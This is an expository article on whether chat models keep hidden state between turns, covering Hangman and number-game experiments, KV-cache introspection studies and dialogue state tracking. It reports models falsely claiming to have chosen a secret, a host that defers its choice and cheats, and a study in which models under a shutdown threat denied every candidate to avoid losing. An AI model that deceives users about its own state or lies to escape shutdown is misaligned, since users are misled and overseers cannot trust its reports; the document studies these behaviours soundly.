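In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) try to settle this question with a proof. In Hangman, the host thinks of a word and shows a blank for each letter. The other player guesses letters, and the host fills in the places where they occur.

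The proof concerns what Baldelli and colleagues call a public-only chat agent, whose replies depend only on the transcript. At turn *t*, the agent draws its reply *y*ₜ from a distribution π(· | *H*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ), where *H*ₜ₋₁ is the transcript before that turn and *x*ₜ is the user's new message. The task requires the agent to choose a secret *s* from a set *D* at the start, without showing it, and then to give replies that follow the rules, *y*ₜ = *R*(*s*, *H*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ). For Hangman, *D* is a dictionary and *R* gives the positions of the guessed letter in *s*.

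Baldelli and colleagues define two properties that a good host should have:

- **Hidden-state consistency:** there is one fixed secret *s* for which every reply equals *R*(*s*, *H*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ).
- **Public underdetermination:** until the rules of the game settle the secret, the transcript also fits at least one other secret.

According to the theorem, no public-only chat agent can guarantee both. For the proof, suppose that the player has guessed A and the board shows six places with an A in the third. The words "planet" and "scarce" both fit. Now the player guesses P. If the secret is "planet", the agent must put a P in the first place, and if it is "scarce", the agent must say that there is no P. But the transcript is the same in both cases, so the probability of each reply is also the same. The two replies can't both have probability 1, so the agent must sometimes be wrong for at least one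 of the two words.

However, a host that plays "planet" in every game sees only public text and satisfies both definitions, so it is a counterexample to the theorem as stated. It needs no memory, because the word is part of its policy and it can work out the correct reply to any guess from the transcript and that word. All its replies fit one fixed secret, so it has hidden-state consistency. After the guess of A, the board still fits "scarce", so it also has public underdetermination.

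A more interesting host could compute its word from the opening message, say by counting the letters and taking the word at that position in a long list. Different openings would lead to different words, and a player who did not know the rule could learn the word only by playing.

The mistake is in the step from one secret to two, which assumes that the secret could be either "planet" or "scarce" given the same transcript, when for these hosts it could not. Baldelli and colleagues do prove that no public-only agent can play correctly for every secret in *D*. Their result covers secrets that could have been different given the same transcript, such as a word picked at random. Kocakir and Ugurdag's adaptation of the theorem to a number game has the same gap.

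*Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It* (2025) defines a "thought" as hidden information that influences the output and is not a deterministic function of the visible input. The host that always picks "planet" has no thought in this sense, only something like a reflex, because the visible input determines its choice. The paper uses rock paper scissors as an example. If a chatbot says it has chosen and really has, its probabilities should already be concentrated on one of the three options.

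Real models partly resemble the host who always picks "planet". When Baldelli and colleagues asked models to reveal their Hangman words, the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models favoured "planet" and the smaller one "python", while two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models leaned toward "elephant" and "apple". When the secret was an illness, two of the four models strongly preferred sarcoidosis, an uncommon inflammatory disease. Because of such habits, a model will sometimes be consistent without storing anything, though the habits are too weak to make it a reliable host.

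### Forking a game of Hangman

Baldelli and colleagues then tested real models by continuing the same game in several ways. After a simple program had played four turns with the model as host, they copied the conversation. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its word, and in each of the others they asked whether the secret was a particular word, using five candidates that all fitted the board. The model passed if it said "yes" to the word it had revealed and "no" to the other four. They also ran a medical version in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness and a student asks about symptoms.

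This test avoids the main weakness of the long yes-no game. Anyone who has the secret in front of them can easily say whether it is "planet", so failing this test is much better evidence that there was no secret.

Each model played 50 games per task. Models that saw only the transcript passed between 2% and 12% of the time in Hangman and between 2% and 26% in the medical game. Their failures took four forms:

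- **Leakage:** the model gives the secret away before the end.
- **Over-confirmation:** it says "yes" to the revealed secret and to at least one other candidate.
- **State substitution:** it denies the revealed secret and confirms a different one.
- **All denial:** it says "no" to every candidate.

The smaller gpt-oss model usually denied everything. The larger one did the same in the medical game, but in Hangman it tended to confirm several words. The results did not depend much on where the game forked. With the larger model as the Hangman host, the pass rate was between 8% and 18% whether the fork came after two, four, six or eight turns.

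The most obvious way to help the models is to keep their reasoning from earlier turns in the context. Baldelli and colleagues also built agents with a private working memory, a short block of notes that the software puts into the context at every turn and the user never sees. In one design, the model decides when to call a tool that changes the notes. In the other, a separate call to the model updates the notes after every reply, and the call that answers the user can only read them. The table shows pass rates when each update replaces the whole block, with Hangman before the slash and the medical game after it.

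| What the model receives | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 2% / 2% | 12% / 26% | 4% / 12% | 12% / 14% |
| Transcript and all earlier reasoning | 94% / 66% | 82% / 54% | 94% / 16% | 98% / 82% |
| Notes that the model updates when it chooses | 50% / 46% | 72% / 50% | 12% / 14% | 78% / 26% |
| Notes that a separate step updates every turn | 76% / 70% | 98% / 96% | 92% / 18% | 100% / 56% |

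The separate step works better than leaving the decision to the model in every column, which suggests that models often fail to save a secret even when they have somewhere to put it. The notes are also cheap. They usually took up fewer than 100 tokens, while retained reasoning needed about ten times as much. Qwen3-32B remained poor at the medical game with every method. Without notes, it often leaked the diagnosis, and if it kept doing so, a private place to write would have been of little use. (Like retained reasoning, the notes are private state but not persistent internal state.)

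Baldelli and colleagues also tried four existing memory systems, which save facts from a conversation and retrieve them later. In Hangman, none of them scored above 14%. One system, Mem0, recorded that the user wanted to play Hangman and had guessed the letter H, but the secret word had never been in the conversation for it to save. In the medical game, Mem0 reached 50% with the larger gpt-oss model, compared with 26% for the transcript alone. It can't have saved the diagnosis, which was never written down either, but perhaps the saved symptoms steered the model toward the same illness in every copy of the game.

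In a word-guessing game on 25 November 2025, Gemini 3's displayed reasoning summary showed that it picked "GALAXY" in the first turn. When the user asked whether the word contained an A, the summary for the second turn gave the word as "JUNGLE", and Gemini replied that there was no A. The model had chosen a word and written it down, but evidently in reasoning that was not available to it in the next turn. Current models that keep their reasoning between turns by default would not lose the word this way, provided that they write it in that reasoning.

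### Deferring the choice

A host can run a guessing game perfectly without ever choosing a secret. Suppose the secret is meant to be a number from 1 to 4, and the player asks whether it is above 2 and then whether it is 3. An honest host who picks a number at random will say "yes" twice only if the number is 3, which has a probability of 1/4. A host who has picked nothing can say "yes" to the first question with probability 2/4, since two of the four numbers are above 2. That leaves 3 and 4, so the host says "yes" to the second question with probability 1/2. The probability of two yeses is again 2/4 × 1/2 = 1/4.

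This works for any such game. Let |*C*₀| be the number of possible secrets and |*C*ₜ| the number that still fit after *t* answers. At each turn, the deferring host imagines a random secret from those that remain and answers as if it were the real one. It therefore gives a particular answer with a probability equal to the share of the remaining secrets that would produce it. The probability of a whole series of answers is

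(|*C*₁| / |*C*₀|) × (|*C*₂| / |*C*₁|) × … × (|*C*ₜ| / |*C*ₜ₋₁|) = |*C*ₜ| / |*C*₀|.

An honest host gives the same series exactly when its secret is one of the |*C*ₜ| that fit, which also has probability |*C*ₜ| / |*C*₀|. No player can tell the two hosts apart from a single game, whatever questions they ask. Asking for the secret in several copies of the game would expose the deferring host, since it could name a different number in each copy.

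Kocakir and Ugurdag apply this argument to Bulls and Cows, a relative of the board game Mastermind. The secret is a five-digit number with no repeated digit and no leading zero, which allows 9 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 27,216 possibilities. After each guess, the host says how many correct digits are in the right place, marked +, and how many are in the wrong place, marked −. If the secret is 12345, the guess 12385 scores +4 and the guess 45987 scores −2.

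They simulated games with a player who always guessed a number that fit the answers so far. The games lasted 5.92 guesses on average with both an honest host and a deferring host. But a host that has not chosen a number can also cheat. When the host always gave the answer that left the most numbers open, the average rose 41%, to 8.37 guesses, and the host never contradicted itself.

Deferring the choice is hard to do well because each answer must be consistent with all the earlier ones. A simulated host that ignored the earlier answers and gave a plausible score each time had contradicted itself in 12% of games after two turns, 52% after four, 79% after five and 100% after seven. Even a host that took the earlier answers into account on 95% of turns contradicted itself in 12% of games, since one wrong answer can leave no choice that fits all the answers, and later answers cannot repair that.

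On 26 November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games against ChatGPT Voice in Turkish. In every game, ChatGPT said it had picked a number, but its answers became contradictory, at turns 4, 5, 5, 7 and 6 respectively. Until then, its answers had narrowed down the possibilities about as fast as an honest host's would. In the fourth game, the first six answers left only one possible number, 73685. When the player guessed it, ChatGPT answered +2. In the fifth game, it gave the same score five times in a row.

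When asked at the end of each game what its number had been, ChatGPT named a number in four of the five games, and each number contradicted at least four of its own answers. In the other game, it said that it had forgotten. Comparing these games with the simulated hosts, Kocakir and Ugurdag estimate that ChatGPT took its earlier answers into account on about 30% of turns, and probably on no more than 60%. This estimate is rough because it is based on only five games, on one account and in one language.

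The contradictions alone do not prove that there was no number. A host that had a number but scored guesses badly would also contradict itself, as GPT-4o did even when it had been told what the object was. The case against a stored number rests on how the system works, and it has one gap because OpenAI does not document whether ChatGPT Voice keeps any reasoning between turns.

### Fixing the number before the first guess

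Private notes would give ChatGPT a number, but it would still have to score the guesses correctly, and the player would have to trust it not to change the number. Kocakir and Ugurdag propose a procedure called Commit-Score-Reveal that deals with both problems:

1. **Commit.** Before the first guess, a program on the server draws a random number and a long random string called a salt. It stores both where the model can't read them. It then computes a hash of the two together, a kind of fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reverse, and the assistant gives this to the player.
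2. **Score.** The assistant passes each guess to the program. The program compares it with the stored number and returns the score, and the assistant reads it out.
3. **Reveal.** When the game ends, the program releases the number and the salt. The player's app computes the hash again and checks that it matches the one from the beginning.

Without the salt, a player could compute the hashes of all 27,216 numbers and see which one matches. The hash also stops the host from switching numbers, because finding another number and salt with the same hash is practically impossible. In a spoken game, the assistant reads out only the first eight characters and the app shows the rest. The player needs them all because eight characters allow only about 4.3 billion different values, and a dishonest host with a fast computer could search through that many.

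Kocakir and Ugurdag have not yet tested the procedure with ChatGPT, although current APIs support the function calls it needs. A simpler option is to put the secret number in a hidden system message. The model would still do its own scoring, though, and might reveal the number if asked, and the player couldn't check anything. If neither option is available, Kocakir and Ugurdag think the assistant should say before the game that it can't keep a secret and offer to be the guesser.

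### Is "I have picked a number" a false statement?

Kocakir and Ugurdag think an assistant that claims to have picked a number when none exists anywhere in the system has made a false statement about itself, whether or not it meant to. Huang and colleagues similarly speak of "false promises".

Shanahan and colleagues would describe the same sentence as role-play. In their view, a language model has no literal beliefs or intentions and so can't lie, but it can play a character who does. Many people in the training text say that they have thought of a number, so a model playing the host will say it too. They also suggest regenerating a false answer several times to find out what kind of falsehood it is. The answer will vary widely if the model made it up, but will stay much the same if it comes from false information stored in the weights. By this test, the number that ChatGPT names at the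 end of a game is probably made up, though Kocakir and Ugurdag did not regenerate the answers to check.

These views are compatible. An actor's line can be false, and a user who spends ten minutes guessing a number that doesn't exist has been misled, whatever happened inside the model. But whether the sentence is false depends on the system around the model. It is true if the model has written a number in reasoning that the system keeps, or if a program has stored one. If a model always plays "planet", its claim to have a word in mind is close enough to true. In Gemini's case, "I have a word in mind" was arguably true when the model wrote it and stopped being true one turn later.

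Calling the sentence a lie also requires some sign that the model had the correct information and said otherwise. Baldelli and colleagues see such a sign in the behaviour of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which all played Hangman as if they had a word and then admitted, when challenged, that they had none stored. GPT-5.1, which powered ChatGPT at the time, called its earlier claim "role-play, not an actual stored state". These admissions are weak evidence, however, because in the challenge the models were told to be completely honest and to admit that they didn't have the word if they couldn't see it in the conversation.

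The word "lie" fits better when the model has recorded a choice. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) had models play Twenty Questions while writing their chosen object in a labelled field of every reply, which kept it in the context. They then copied the game and asked about a different object in each copy. Without any threat, no model denied all the objects. When the instructions said the model would be shut down if it lost, Gemini 2.5 Flash denied them all in 26.72% of games and Qwen3-235B in 42%, while GPT-4o never did. The smaller gpt-oss model also tended to deny every candidate in the Hangman games of Baldelli and colleagues, but it had no word on record there, and each "no" was, strictly speaking, correct.

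## What stored activations carry from one turn to the next

When the user in the cat conversation asks which other names came close, the network can recompute from the words alone which names suit a grey cat. It can also use attention to read what it computed in the first turn.

A chat model keeps no state between turns in the sense that, when a transformer is served in the ordinary way, nothing persists beyond what the tokens determine. But later turns do use what the network computed in earlier ones, because attention at each new token uses the keys and values of the tokens before it, whether the server has kept them or has to compute them again.

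However, attention gives later tokens access to only some of the model's earlier activations. Each layer computes its keys and values from the output of the layer below, so if a result first appears in layer 40, later tokens can access it only from layer 41 upward. They cannot access the last layer's activations at all, even though these determine the probabilities. Any information about earlier "intentions" that the model can retrieve must therefore already be present in a lower layer.

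### A word the model did not choose

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Claude models use such earlier results. The user asked which word came to mind on reading a sentence such as "Snowflakes drifted lazily from the gray sky." Lindsey then prefilled the reply, writing a random word such as "bread" in place of the model's own answer. In the next turn the user asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?", and the models usually said it was an accident.

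A model could reach that answer by estimating again what it would have said, or by comparing "bread" with the activations it computed while reading the sentence. To find out which, Lindsey left the text unchanged and added a concept vector, a list of numbers that represents a concept, to those activations. Lindsey made the vector for bread by recording the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for 100 other words. With this vector added, Claude Opus 4.1 more often said that it had meant to say "bread". It also made up reasons why bread had come to mind.

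Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words. The matching word's vector reduced the denials more than a random word's vector did. Adding the vector after the prefilled word, at the user's follow-up question, had no similar effect. This suggests that a trace of bread in the activations is not enough by itself to make the model say yes.

The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and weaker in many other Claude models. In Opus 4.1 it peaked when the injection was slightly over halfway through the network. Injecting about two thirds of the way through, which worked best in Lindsey's other introspection tests, was ineffective here.

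The vector may have made the sentence itself seem to be about bread, in which case the model could naturally answer "bread" without consulting anything like a plan. Lindsey also measured how often the model could still copy the sentence word for word, but a model might copy a sentence correctly and still misjudge its topic. Whether or not the model consulted a plan, its answer in the second turn depended on activations from the first.

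### Detecting a change made in the previous turn

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, separated the two turns more strictly. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 64 layers, and proceeded as follows:

1. They ran the model on a fixed user message and a fixed reply while adding a concept vector in layers 21 to 42.
2. They stopped adding the vector but kept the KV cache.
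3. They added a second user message, which asked whether the model detected an injected thought in its previous message.
4. They fixed the start of the answer as "The answer is" and read off the probability that the next word was "yes".

The transcript was the same with and without the injection, so any difference in the answer had to come from the cache.

With the plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added a document to the first message that explained how the KV cache carries information forward and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. Averaging the hits and the correct denials gives an accuracy of (39.9 + 99.2) / 2, or about 70%, where guessing would give 50%.

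Pearson-Vogel and colleagues checked whether the injection had merely confused the model. Across a range of prompts, random noise of the same strength raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 points for real concept vectors. Answers to questions such as "Is the Earth a planet?" moved by less than 0.2 points. Answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, moved by up to 25.8 points, so part of the effect may be that an injection tips answers the model was already unsure of.

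Accuracy also varied with the wording and the model. When the researchers asked only whether a concept seemed "particularly salient", accuracy was between 68% and 84%, and was highest when meaningless placeholder text replaced the document. When they falsely told the model that they had altered its weights, the explanatory document brought accuracy to 84%, higher than with the true description. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, because the model reported an injection in 97% of the conversations that had none. In Qwen2.5-72B, accuracy with the document was 88.6%.

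The researchers also asked the model which of nine concepts they had injected, using a numbered list in shuffled order. They read its answers from layer 62 with the logit lens, which converts a layer's activations into token probabilities. With the explanatory document, the answers carried 1.05 bits of information about the injected concept, out of a possible log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. The model put 99.7% of its probability on the correct answer when the concept was "programming" and 95.6% when it was "truth", but only 0.4% when it was "cats" and 0.2% when it was "bread". The high figures partly reflect a general preference, since "programming" received 43% of the probability on average across all nine concepts.

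The signal was much clearer inside the network than in its output. The probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that training may have taught the model to deny unusual abilities, but they did not test this.

Researchers dispute whether any of this is introspection. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named an injected concept in about 20% of trials, with no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, repeated this with open-weight models and added a condition in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with the concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B frequently reported an injection in that condition, even though their activations had not been altered. When the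 models could also attribute the change to the prompt, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The models may therefore detect only that something is unusual. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), another replication in open models, also found the results highly sensitive to the prompt, but it reported some evidence of introspection that its controls did not explain.

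A general signal that something is unusual would not be enough to pick the right concept from a list of nine, so Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have evidence of something more specific. They do not claim that the model monitors its own states, and they offer "concept-specific intervention reporting" as another name for what they measured. Such reporting is enough to show that activations from one turn can affect the answer in the next when the text is identical.

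### Settling on a topic before the first word

Injected vectors come from outside the model, so experiments with them leave open what it stores by itself. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave the base and assistant-trained versions of Llama-3.1-70B eight open-ended requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and collected 50 replies to each. For all eight requests, the assistant version covered fewer topics than the base model, and its most common topic came up more often.

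G. and Lindsey conclude that the assistant version commits to a topic before its first output token. If all 50 replies were about pizza, the request alone would have determined the topic, since nothing had been sampled yet. If the replies were spread evenly over ten foods, sampling would have determined it. A topic determined by the request needs no persistent internal state, because the network will arrive at it again whenever it processes the same request, like a Hangman host that always plays "planet".

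The researchers then forced the model off its preferred topic by starting its reply with words such as "Haggis is". They measured the entropy of the following tokens,

*H* = −Σᵥ *p*ᵥ log *p*ᵥ,

where *p*ᵥ is the probability of token *v*. Entropy is near zero when one token has almost all the probability and high when many tokens are plausible. In all eight domains, the assistant version had higher entropy when "Haggis is" (or its equivalent) followed the open request than when it followed a request to describe haggis. The base model showed the opposite pattern. G. and Lindsey take this as a sign that the prefilled words conflicted with a topic the assistant version had already settled on.

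To test where the model keeps that information, researchers told it that someone might have written the start of its reply, then asked it to answer the question and afterward judge whether this had happened. They also replaced the cached keys and values at the user's tokens with those from a paired request of the same length. This worked even when they made the replacement after the model had finished its answer, which left the answer's own activations unchanged.

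In one version of the test, the model freely chose a food and wrote about it, and normally judged the reply to be its own. When the researchers swapped in the cached entries from "Describe haggis", the model judged that someone had prefilled its reply. The researchers tried starting the swap at several points and could produce this error in all eight domains, but starting at the first generated token worked in only five.

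In the reverse version, the reply did begin with prefilled words about haggis. The researchers used the five domains in which the model reliably detected the prefill, giving the correct verdict a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. After they swapped in the entries from the haggis request, that probability fell below 0.01 in four domains and to 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements.

G. and Lindsey describe the swapped entries as the model's stored intent, but those entries also carry the user's question. If the cached entries record a question about haggis, a reply about pizza will look out of place and a reply about haggis will look normal, whether or not the model planned a reply. The experiment establishes that the verdict depends on cached entries at the user's tokens, and that the model still reads them when it judges the reply, but not whether they hold a plan for the reply or only a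 record of the request.

### What an altered cache can prove

In an ordinary conversation, the weights and tokens determine every key and value. Lindsey, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, and G. and Lindsey all intervened so that they no longer did. The reply then changed although the weights and the context stayed the same, so the system had persistent internal state by the definition given earlier, but only because the researchers had put it there. Their results show what a network can read from its cache, but they cannot show that the cache normally contains hidden information.

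Another weakness of injected vectors, as Lindsey acknowledges, is that models never encounter them in training. A model that responds to a strong artificial signal may still not respond to the weaker traces left by its own processing. The swapped entries of G. and Lindsey are better in this respect because each came from the normal processing of a normal request, and only the combination was artificial.

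Experiments that change only the text avoid the problem, but they cannot easily show that a model consults its earlier activations. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) wrote replies for Claude Opus 4.5 that went against its usual preferences, such as favouring blockbuster games over indie games. When asked, the model correctly disowned 9% to 35% of these replies, depending on how the researchers had inserted them, and it never disowned its own. When the researchers had fabricated a whole earlier turn, the model returned to its usual preference in 28% of cases while still accepting the fabricated turn as its own. Style explains some of the detection, and in another test the model pointed to hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left in the messages. Such clues are in the text itself, so the model may not need its earlier activations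 to detect inserted replies.

In normal use, the model could in principle recompute everything the cache gives it. The cache can still be useful because the network has a fixed number of layers to process each token, and reading a stored result may leave more of them for other work.

Some experimental serving systems do let the cache differ from what the model would compute from the current text. *KV-LTM* (2026) points out that this can happen when a method rearranges or combines stored pieces of a cache. When software replaces part of a conversation with a summary, *PatchKV* (2026) keeps most of the cached entries for the text that follows and repairs some of them. The kept entries still reflect the full history that the summary replaced. This implements the shortcut described earlier and gives a transformer persistent internal state.

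PatchKV was 2.5 to 3.9 times faster than recomputing the entries, and its answers were also more accurate in several of nine combinations of model and task. Its developers attribute the higher accuracy to the richer history behind the old entries. Reusing the entries without repair lowered F1, a measure of accuracy, by 51.5 to 85.1 points on the three tasks with Llama-3.3-70B.

A mismatch can also arise when the developer updates the model, because the new weights would not produce the same cache as the old ones. *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (2026) studies new versions that read a cache computed with the old weights.

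These systems could even preserve a random choice if the model had written it down. If the reasoning contained "my number is 37" and the software deleted the reasoning but kept the cached entries for the visible reply, those entries might still encode the number. No current product is known to do this.

### When true and false answers change places

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, left the cache alone in their main experiments and studied how ordinary text changes a model's activations. They used a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations. Theirs gave each answer to a yes-or-no question a score φ, which was high if the activations looked like those of a true answer and low if they looked like those of a false one. They measured how well the scores separated the two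 with

margin = Σ [φ(question, true answer) − φ(question, false answer)],

adding up over all the questions. If the true answer to a question scores 3 and the false one −2, that question contributes 5. If the scores later become −1 and 2, it contributes −3, and the probe now takes the false answer for the true one.

The researchers easily produced such a reversal in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They told the model that it was opposite day and gave two examples of wrong answers, and the margin became negative. The probe had evidently learned to detect the expected answer, which is usually the true one. They therefore trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day examples, so that it had to use a signal that tracked the truth in both.

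The new probe reversed too. In one conversation the model discussed its own consciousness, and in another it explained the spiritual power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god. By the end of each, the margin for questions on the topic was negative, while the margin for general science questions had changed little. The model's own answers followed a similar pattern, as the table shows. (For consciousness, the researchers counted a denial of conscious experience as correct.)

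| Questions about | Correct with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The researchers replayed existing scripts of both conversations as if Gemma had written its side. When they let Gemma write its own replies in the consciousness conversation, the result was similar. Whether Gemma had written the replies made little difference compared with what the text contained. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Science fiction stories had much less effect, even one about a language model that becomes conscious. The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12B version of Gemma,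 and the 4B version changed little.

These reversals are compatible with the proof that later tokens never change the activations of earlier ones. Lampinen and colleagues asked each question again at different points in the conversation. The model had no stored opinion about chakras to overwrite. The cached entries from the first turn stayed the same, but the network processed the later question with more text before it.

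The meaning of the probe's reversal is less clear. The model may have come to treat the false claims as true, or the probe may have stopped measuring truth in that context. Lampinen and colleagues favour a role-play explanation, in which the activations reflect the part the model is playing. One exchange in which the model criticized its earlier claims about chakras moved the margin much of the way back, though it remained negative. In a separate experiment, they pushed the activations in a direction that made the model more likely to answer "yes" when there was no conversation. After the chakras conversation, the same push made "no" more likely, but after the consciousness conversation it had much the same effect as it did without a conversation. They tested only a few conversations. The probe also read activations after the answer was in the text, so its scores may not reflect what causes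 the model to choose an answer.

A person's belief can last for years without the person thinking about it. A language model's weights also last, which explains why Gemma kept answering science questions correctly in every conversation except the one about opposite day. But the model computes what it treats as true at a given point from both the weights and the text so far. A stable belief is therefore one the model arrives at across many different contexts, and a single question in an empty chat cannot establish that it does.

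## How user intent is inferred from a transcript

A model also has to use its weights and the text so far to compute what the user wants, which users rarely state in full. Suppose a model suggests "Pewter" as a name for a grey cat and the user replies, "Something shorter." The reply mentions neither a cat nor a name. The user's intent is what they want done, including conditions they have not stated. Here, they want a cat name shorter than "Pewter", and probably one that still suits a grey cat. The task state is the set of requirements, decisions and partial results that hold at this point in the conversation. It includes the cat's colour, the rejection of "Pewter" and the new limit on length.

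A clear message can still leave the user's intent in doubt. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue* (Wang, Zhu and Ning, 2026) describes a user who wants to plan a trip with a spouse and children, and later asks for a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. The user may be planning on a babysitter or may have forgotten about the children, and it is impossible to tell which from the words alone.

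*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between an unclear goal and missing details. "Help me work on this text" has an unclear goal, because the user may want a translation or a summary. "Recommend a laptop" has a clear goal, but the assistant doesn't know the budget or what the laptop is for.

### Slots and beliefs in earlier dialogue systems

Before large language models, spoken booking and information systems stored the task state explicitly, in a table with a slot for each piece of information the task required, such as the price range, the area and the type of food. The program filled in the slots as the user spoke. A flow chart then determined the next step, such as asking for the area if that slot was empty.

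These systems were expensive to build and often fragile, according to *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013). Speech recognition still got 15% to 30% of words wrong in places such as cars and public spaces. If the software misrecognized "cheap" as "Chinese", the wrong value went into the table, and the program needed a special routine to remove it.

Researchers therefore replaced the single table with a belief state, a probability distribution over everything the user might want. The program stored this distribution and updated it after every turn:

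*b*ₜ₊₁(*s*′) = η P(*o*ₜ₊₁ | *s*′, *a*ₜ) Σₛ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*ₜ) *b*ₜ(*s*).

Here *b*ₜ(*s*) is the probability of state *s* after turn *t*, *a*ₜ is what the system last said or did, and *o*ₜ₊₁ is what it heard next. The factor η makes the new probabilities add up to one, and the sum allows for changes such as a user's change of mind. If the goal stays the same, the formula becomes the ordinary version of Bayes' rule:

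new belief in a goal = η × P(message | goal) × old belief in that goal.

Suppose the program assigns a probability of 0.5 to the user wanting a cheap restaurant and 0.5 to the user wanting a mid-priced one. The user then asks for "something nice for a birthday". Suppose people who want a cheap restaurant would say this with probability 0.2, and people who want a mid-priced one with probability 0.6. Multiplying each by 0.5 gives 0.1 for cheap and 0.3 for mid-priced. Dividing each result by their sum, 0.4, gives 25% for cheap and 75% for mid-priced.

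Next the user adds "not too pricey", which has a probability of 0.7 if they want a cheap restaurant and 0.4 if they want a mid-priced one. Multiplying these by the previous beliefs gives 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175 and 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3, so the belief becomes about 37% for cheap and 63% for mid-priced. A mid-priced restaurant is still the better guess, but a cheap one is a serious possibility.

With a belief state, a single misheard word mattered less, and the system would eventually understand a user who kept repeating something. When a user objected, the system shifted probability to another goal. But Young and colleagues note that even a moderately sized system could have more than 10¹⁰ states. That was too many to track in full, so developers kept only the most likely ones or tracked each slot more or less separately.

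The program did not need to store its estimate between turns. Multiplying all the probabilities at once gives 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.07 for cheap and 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12 for mid-priced, which is again 37% to 63%. A system that has the whole transcript can discard its estimate after every turn and recalculate it.

### What a language model has instead

A language model starts again from the whole transcript each turn, but it need not explicitly estimate what the user wants, for example by computing a probability for "cheap". Its training only requires it to produce a good next token.

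Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, looked for something like a slot table in the activations of eight open-weight models. They used MultiWOZ, a standard collection of conversations about booking hotels, trains, restaurants and similar services. Each model reads a conversation and writes a database query, and a probe reads the activations at the last position before the query begins.

At that position, the probe could identify the current topic very well (F1 of 0.93 to 0.98) and the slots the user had filled fairly well (0.75 to 0.81). It recovered a slot's value with 96% to 99% accuracy at the words where the user had stated it, but with only 18% to 31% accuracy three turns later, just before the query. When the researchers wrote the slot's name at that point, accuracy rose to between 62% and 94%. The models seem to represent which slots the user has filled, and to look up the values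 when needed.

Dokme and Heck blocked attention to the words in which the user had stated a value. The share of correct values fell from 47–61% to 20–24%, while blocking other text of the same length made almost no difference. Accuracy would have fallen less if the model had already copied the values into a table elsewhere in its activations.

### Asking a model to write out the state

Developers can also ask a language model to write the slot table in words, a task called dialogue state tracking. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-User Dialogue*, define the update as

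DSₜ = DSₜ₋₁ ∪ (slots and values inferred at turn *t*),

where DSₜ is the state after turn *t*. The usual score is joint goal accuracy, the share of turns at which every value in the table is correct. This is a strict measure. If a table has ten slots and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole table is right only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time.

*Large Language Models as Zero-shot Dialogue State Tracker through Function Calling* (2024) treats the table as a function call, the format models use to call tools. With this method, ChatGPT beat the previous best average by 5.6 percentage points. A year later, Song and colleagues measured 57.8% for GPT-4o and 62.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving either model any examples.

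In *GEM*, Zhu, Suresh and colleagues (2026) report only 32.5% for the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet without examples and 38.4% with them. Song and colleagues scored each kind of booking separately, so these lower scores don't mean that Claude got worse. Zhu and colleagues reached 65.2% with a system in which small trained networks choose the relevant slots and Claude fills in the values. This suggests that Claude's main difficulty was deciding which slots to include, for which the dataset has its own conventions.

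These models are all old now, and a system can often complete a booking without a perfect table. *DarwinTOD* (2026) reports that a system built on GPT-5.1 completed 96.5% of the tasks in one version of MultiWOZ and 98.3% in a later one.

Writing out the state does not always help a model act on it. When Dokme and Heck tried this with five models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, the share of exactly correct queries rose from 31.8% to 35.3% and task success from 27.2% to 32.8%, but about half of the queries that had been correct became incorrect. A more cautious method, which started from the model's own query and changed only what the probe and the user's words supported, raised exactly correct queries to 62.1% and task success to 37.1%, and preserved 96.5% of the correct queries. Even when the researchers supplied almost perfect queries, these models completed only 42.3% of the tasks, so most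 of their failures had some other cause.

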